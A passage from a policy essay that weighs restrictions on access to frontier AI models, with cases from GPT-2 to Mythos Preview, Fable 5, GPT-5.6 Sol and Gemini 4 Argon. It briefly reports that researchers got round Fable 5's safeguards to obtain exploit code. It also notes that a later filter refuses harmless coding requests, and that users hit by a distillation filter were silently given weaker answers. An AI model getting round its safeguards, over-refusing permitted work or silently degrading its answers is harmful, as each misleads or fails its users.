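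Outside researchers also need access to the records. Dobkin and colleagues had workplace drug tests only up to April 2006, too early to follow the last states to act for a full year. They asked the testing company for more data but did not get it. An AI developer controls far more of the evidence about its own restrictions and has a financial interest in the result. Before a restriction begins, the developer should agree on which records researchers will receive, which outcomes they will measure and for how long.

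## Judging decisions to restrict access to powerful AI

AI developers and the US government have restricted access to several powerful models since 2019. None has published all the records needed for a full evaluation, but the public facts are sometimes enough to show which side of the welfare test is larger.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible English. The company warned that people could use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam, so it published only a small version at first. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

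For nine months, almost nobody outside OpenAI and a few research partners could use the full GPT-2 model. People without access lost little, because the model had few commercial uses and researchers could study the smaller versions. A substitute also appeared quickly. In August 2019, two computer science graduates from Brown University published a model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

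The added harm from releasing the full model depended on how much better it was than the versions already public. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from each version, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and a version about a quarter of its size scored 6.07. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay therefore probably prevented little harm, but it also had little downside, and it preserved the option of withholding weights that OpenAI could not have recalled once published. Landolt and colleagues treat the delay as a forerunner of the defender-first windows they study.

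### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The danger was much better documented when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws that software developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a computer just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

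Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public because it feared that such models would make cyberattacks more frequent and more destructive. It gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, and offered them up to $100 million in free use. Everyone else had to use Claude Opus 4.6 or a rival's model. Anthropic said it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

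The clearest evidence of a benefit comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. An earlier scan with Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes, while the first scan with Mythos Preview led to 271, all in Firefox 150. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, elite human researchers could have found every flaw Mozilla had seen. A wealthy attacker could therefore have found any of them already, and the model mainly made the search cheaper. But the fixes protect users from every attacker, including those who would never have used Mythos.

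The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders if they can fix their software and get the fixes to users quickly. Most open-source maintainers have not kept up. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reported that by 22 May Anthropic had told maintainers about 1,596 flaws and could confirm fixes for 97. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 fixes.

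Between those dates, Anthropic disclosed about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw. The true number of fixes is probably higher, because Anthropic counts only those it knows about. The count was 97 one month after Firefox 150 came out, so it also seems to leave out Mozilla's 271 fixes.

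Anthropic blames the low number of fixes on the human effort needed to verify and fix each flaw. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the number suspicious and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. The security firm VulnCheck questions whether the flaws are as severe as Claude rated them, since some may be in parts of a program that an attacker cannot reach. If many of the flaws are minor, the project has achieved less than the totals suggest, but the model was also less dangerous than they suggest.

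The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class, until Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Anthropic's new Mythos 5 but has much stronger safeguards. The public could then use the model for most purposes, though its filters blocked some requests. At Commey's baseline rates, defenders with a nine-week window have about a one in three chance of deploying protection before attackers find a substitute.

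In a rough calculation, the verdict depends on how much open access to Mythos Preview would have raised the cost of cybercrime and the value of AI to users. Anthropic put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at around $500 billion a year, while admitting that it is hard to estimate. If open access would have raised that cost by 1%, a nine-week delay saved about $860 million. Collis and Brynjolfsson valued generative AI at $97 billion a year to American users. If Mythos Preview would have raised that value by 5%, the delay cost those users about $840 million.

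Nobody has measured either percentage. The 5% may be too high, because Anthropic priced the model at $125 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, more than most people would pay for everyday use. But the calculation leaves out foreign users. I think the restriction was probably worthwhile, because attackers had no open-weight equivalent that spring and the wait was short, but the evidence doesn't show how large the gain was.

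### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both new models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

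The government cited national security, but Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

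Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. In the earlier notation, p₁ was no higher than p₀ for these tasks, so access to Fable 5 added no harm.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, also reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the order had a factual basis, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The government may have had other evidence, but it did not give Anthropic any in writing.

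The order lasted 19 days, long enough to be expensive. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Suppose 200 million of them valued it at only $1 a month more than the models they could still use. Losing it for 19 days would have cost them about $127 million. If a successful attack does $200 million of damage, the shutdown would have had to prevent more than one attack every 30 days to be worthwhile. It is hard to believe it prevented that many, since attackers could do the same things with weaker models.

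A suspension of a few days would have been easier to defend. Anthropic hosts the model, so the government could reverse the decision, and an unexplained way round the safeguards might have been the first sign of a more serious problem. But Anthropic said on the first day that other public models could find the same flaws, and government testers could have checked that claim quickly.

On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. If the technique gave attackers nothing new, those extra refusals continue to hinder users with little benefit.

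### GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon

On the day the government eased the order on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol. At the government's request, OpenAI limited access to roughly 20 government-approved customers, whom it did not name. OpenAI said that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's own risk threshold. The company still saw a risk of unexpected harm, particularly if people combined Sol with other tools. It called the restriction temporary and expected to widen access within weeks.

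Nobody outside OpenAI and the government can judge this restriction properly, because neither has published the list of customers or the reasons for approving them. The 20 approved customers might have been the organisations best placed to protect the public, or just the ones officials knew. Sol later failed every time on AISI's hardest test network, which suggests that its danger had limits, but that network was unusually well protected. A few weeks' delay probably did little harm to most users, since they could use older models.

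Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon to selected cyber defenders for only 13 days, starting on 30 September 2026. They got the model through Google's Fairwind Program, without the safeguards on cybersecurity work. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that Google wanted to refine those safeguards with feedback from these first users. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release.

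Argon had close substitutes, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already released strong models while Google fell behind. Attackers and safe users could both use those models, so the restriction probably prevented little harm and deprived safe users of little benefit. At Commey's rates, thirteen days gives defenders only about an 8% chance of deploying protection first, but they can still do useful work in that time. Google said that the security firm Wiz used Argon to find a serious flaw, missed by earlier models, in software used by hospitals worldwide.

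Google opened the model to the public on 13 October and extended Fairwind to hundreds more partners at the same time. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports that developers, businesses and paying subscribers around the world could then use the model.

### What is open in December 2026

By December, the main restrictions at the three largest American developers were on how people could use a model. Most people can use a version with safeguards, and approved users can get one that refuses less:

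| Developer | Open to the public | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable and Opus models, with filters | Mythos 5.1, and fewer filters on other models |
| OpenAI | General models such as GPT-6 Sol, with ordinary safeguards | GPT-6 Cyber, GPT-Rosalind, and general models that refuse less |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, with safeguards | Argon without cyber safeguards |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3, including its weights | Nothing |

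On 6 October, Anthropic replaced its single group of Glasswing members with a broader system, in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access under its Cyber Verification Program. This is close to the arrangement that did best in the earlier example of researchers and attackers. It also makes mistakes less harmful, because an ordinary programmer whom the filter wrongly blocks loses only one answer, whereas people outside Glasswing in April could not use the model at all.

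### Whether open weights make restrictions futile

A common objection is based on the last row of the table. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, published after the government lifted the June order, argues that a permanent block is unworkable because Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best American ones. The United States could ban Chinese models, but China's home market would keep their developers in business. Chinese companies might take longer to match Mythos because they have fewer chips, but the magazine thought the delay would be a year at most.

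That is a strong argument against permanent restrictions, but most of the restrictions above lasted only days or weeks. In the running example, even a four-month delay can prevent much more harm than safe users suffer by waiting. The Economist itself calls a period of testing followed by staggered release to trusted institutions "a good start".

It also has a better argument for keeping restrictions short. Societies adapt to AI more easily when it improves gradually. If regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access would become very powerful, and everyone else would face a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the models came out.

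Other critics think developers should publish the best models' weights too. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default, and restrict them only on strong evidence of a serious risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Otherwise, it argues, people will depend on a few companies for an essential technology, with no way to inspect it, adapt it to local needs or keep their data on their own computers.

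These benefits are real, as Hugging Face found when it needed an open model to investigate the attack on its network. But the article's claim that the best models gave attackers only a negligible advantage relied on evidence from 2025. AISI's tests have since made that claim outdated, at least for break-ins to computer networks. Requiring strong evidence before any restriction also ignores the value of waiting when a release can't be undone.

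The article's own proposal would help with this by requiring outside tests before release and a written decision that accounts for the known risks. A developer could then publish a model's weights once tests showed that the model added little to what was already available.

### Concentrated power and neglected repairs

A restriction can also do harm by giving a few organisations too much control. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that limits on access concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies, and distract from repairing the weak computer systems that make attacks so damaging.

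The first complaint fits Glasswing's early months well. Its partners included several of the world's largest technology companies, and anything they learned about using the model would help them against smaller competitors. The welfare test can include those competitors' losses, but it is a poor measure of the political influence the partners may gain. A nine-week restriction is unlikely to change who holds power, but restricting every new model for years might, even if each decision looked sensible by itself.

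Federal budget plans also lend some support to the complaint about repairs. The government was restricting a model because the model could find weaknesses, while planning to spend less on dealing with them. The Trump administration proposed cutting the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's budget by $700 million for 2027, which is 175 times the $4 million that Anthropic donated to open-source security groups when it launched Glasswing.

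Anyone can still pay for repairs while access is restricted, and the restriction can give people more time to finish them. Without repairs, attackers will find many of the same flaws when an equivalent model comes out. The slow progress on open-source fixes suggests that a little more money for maintainers would do more good than a longer delay. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, and argues mainly against treating restrictions as a lasting substitute for better defences.

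### Approval without settled rules

Customers needed the government's approval to use GPT-5.6 Sol before officials had worked out how the vetting process would operate. An executive order of 2 June had described a voluntary process for vetting the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that political appointees were deciding company by company who could use the model, without a law or any oversight.

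The government could reply that the models arrived faster than any legislature could act. Fixed rules also go out of date quickly, and a rule written for GPT-5.6 Sol might be little use for a model that designs viruses. Some discretion is unavoidable. The process also got faster, since Google took part and still released Argon within two weeks.

Unclear rules hurt even companies that eventually get approval. A hospital that builds its security around Fable 5 has to allow for the chance that officials will switch it off again without warning. Similarly, civilian GPS users worried for years that the government would degrade the signal again. A time limit and published reasons would remove much of this uncertainty, and officials would keep their discretion over difficult cases.

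Anthropic and several partners have started drafting a common scale for judging ways round a model's safeguards. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the technique takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
- how easily others can find it

The first criterion is close to added harm as defined here. Amazon's technique would have scored very low on it, because weaker models could do the same tasks. A government that used this scale in June would have had good reason to leave Fable 5 available. But the companies writing the scale also sell the models, so someone else should set the scores that trigger a restriction.

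### Use inside the companies

Rules about public release do not affect people who already have access to the model at work. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. Thousands of Google employees were using Argon while the company still withheld it from the public.

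Staff are a much smaller group than the public, and their employer knows who they are. Suppose a model is available to 5,000 employees and a million members of the public, one in 10,000 users is dangerous, and each dangerous user does $20 million of expected harm. The expected harm is then $10 million from staff and $2 billion from the public, which is a good reason to deal with public access first.

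It is a weaker reason if staff have a stronger model or fewer filters. If each dangerous employee could do $200 million of harm, the expected total harm would rise to $100 million, and a limit on public release would prevent none of it. The company would need other measures, such as letting fewer employees use the model without filters and having someone outside their team review the records. The June order applied to Anthropic's staff, but it barred only foreign employees, and nationality is poor evidence that someone plans a cyberattack.

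### What developers and governments leave out

A developer that decides for itself who gets a model bears only part of the harm the model causes, so it has a reason to release the model too freely. But Anthropic withheld a model it could have sold, perhaps because its leaders cared about the harm to others or because withholding it cost less than it seemed.

Serving a large model takes a lot of computing power. In *Cut Off*, the policy writer Anton Leicht points out that Anthropic was so short of computing power that it was looking for spare capacity at its rival xAI. A company that cannot serve many more customers gives up little revenue by limiting a new model to a few.

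Restricting access can also raise the price a developer can charge. Suppose 200 companies would each pay $1 million for a model that anyone can use, but $3 million if their competitors cannot have it. Restricting access then brings the developer an extra $400 million from the same customers. If they pay the extra only because they expect to take business from competitors, society gains nothing from the extra payment. There is no evidence that this was Anthropic's reason for restricting access, and it gave its partners free use at first. Still, the incentive is a good reason not to let a developer decide alone how long a restriction should last.

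Fable 5's first safeguards showed how a developer can mix public safety with its own interests. They blocked requests about cyberattacks and dangerous biology, as well as distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers. Users who triggered the distillation filter got a weaker model's answer without being told. According to the Stimson Center, researchers objected that this would hold back open-source AI, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after release. Distillation might spread dangerous abilities, but it also threatens the developer's sales, and a hidden filter makes it hard for outsiders to tell which of these the developer is trying to prevent.

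A government does not need the model to make money, and it can give weight to victims whom the developer ignores, but it has other interests. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced Fable 5's approval, he said the work would "strengthen America's leadership in AI". That may be a legitimate aim, but it isn't the same as reducing harm. Leicht suggests that an intelligence agency might want to delay defenders' access so that it can use software flaws before anyone fixes them.

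Handing the decision to an independent body could reduce both problems. Anthropic has suggested that such a body, with members from business and government, might eventually run projects like Glasswing. The Economist points to finance and electric power, where industry bodies do much of the oversight under government supervision. It would have elected leaders decide how much risk to accept and technical experts test the models. An industry body for AI might still favour its largest members, so small companies, independent researchers and other countries would need a say.

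### National and global welfare

People in other countries have the least influence over American decisions. Leicht expects them to get powerful models later than Americans, or on worse terms, because developers will restrict models for security and will not have enough computing power for everyone, and because the US government may use access as a bargaining tool in unrelated disputes such as trade.

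Whether barring foreigners improves welfare depends on whose welfare counts. In the running example, suppose that 60% of the safe users and 80 of the 100 dangerous users are foreign. Suppose also that half of the harm falls on Americans and that h is $2 million. Ignoring the dangerous users' own small gains, welfare in millions of dollars is:

| Policy | Counting everyone | Counting only Americans |
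|---|---|---|
| Open access | 800 | 300 |
| Bar all foreigners | 360 | 380 |
| Screen everyone (d = 80%, f = 2%) | 940 | 372 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

If only Americans' welfare counts, barring foreigners is the best of these policies, because it stops as many attackers as the screening rule and the 600,000 safe people it excludes are not counted in the total. If everyone's welfare counts, it is much worse than open access. The June order was meant to bar foreigners, but Anthropic could not identify them, so the order had the effect of the ban in the last row, which is the worst policy in both columns.

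Even the American column overstates the case for barring foreigners because it omits what the American developer earns from them. If the developer earns more than about $14 a year from each foreign customer, screening everyone is better for Americans too. This threshold rises to about $27 if the government would also screen Americans while barring foreigners. Foreign customers who lose access may also switch to Chinese models and not come back, which the Stimson Center considers a serious risk for the United States.

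A shortage of computing power reduces the loss from excluding foreigners. If a developer can serve only a million customers, refusing a French company leaves room for an American one, and the world loses only the difference between what the two would have gained. This reduction does not apply to an order that shuts the model off for everyone, and it shrinks as companies build more data centres.

Some of Leicht's fears have not come true so far. He complained that almost all of Glasswing's first partners were American, but in June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. The Cloud Security Alliance reported that they came from more than 15 countries. Google released Argon worldwide. But the June order showed that all foreign customers, including those in allied countries, could lose access overnight.

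Leicht suggests that other countries offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access. A company that broke the agreement would lose the electricity supply to an expensive data centre. He also recommends that these countries improve their own defences, so that developers have less reason to hold models back.

The United States would benefit from those defences too. OpenBSD, where Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old flaw, is based in Canada, and volunteers in many countries maintain other software that American hospitals and banks use. If a rule keeps those volunteers from finding a flaw, Americans who run the software stay exposed to it. Even a government that cared only about its own citizens would therefore have good reason to give some foreigners access before most Americans.
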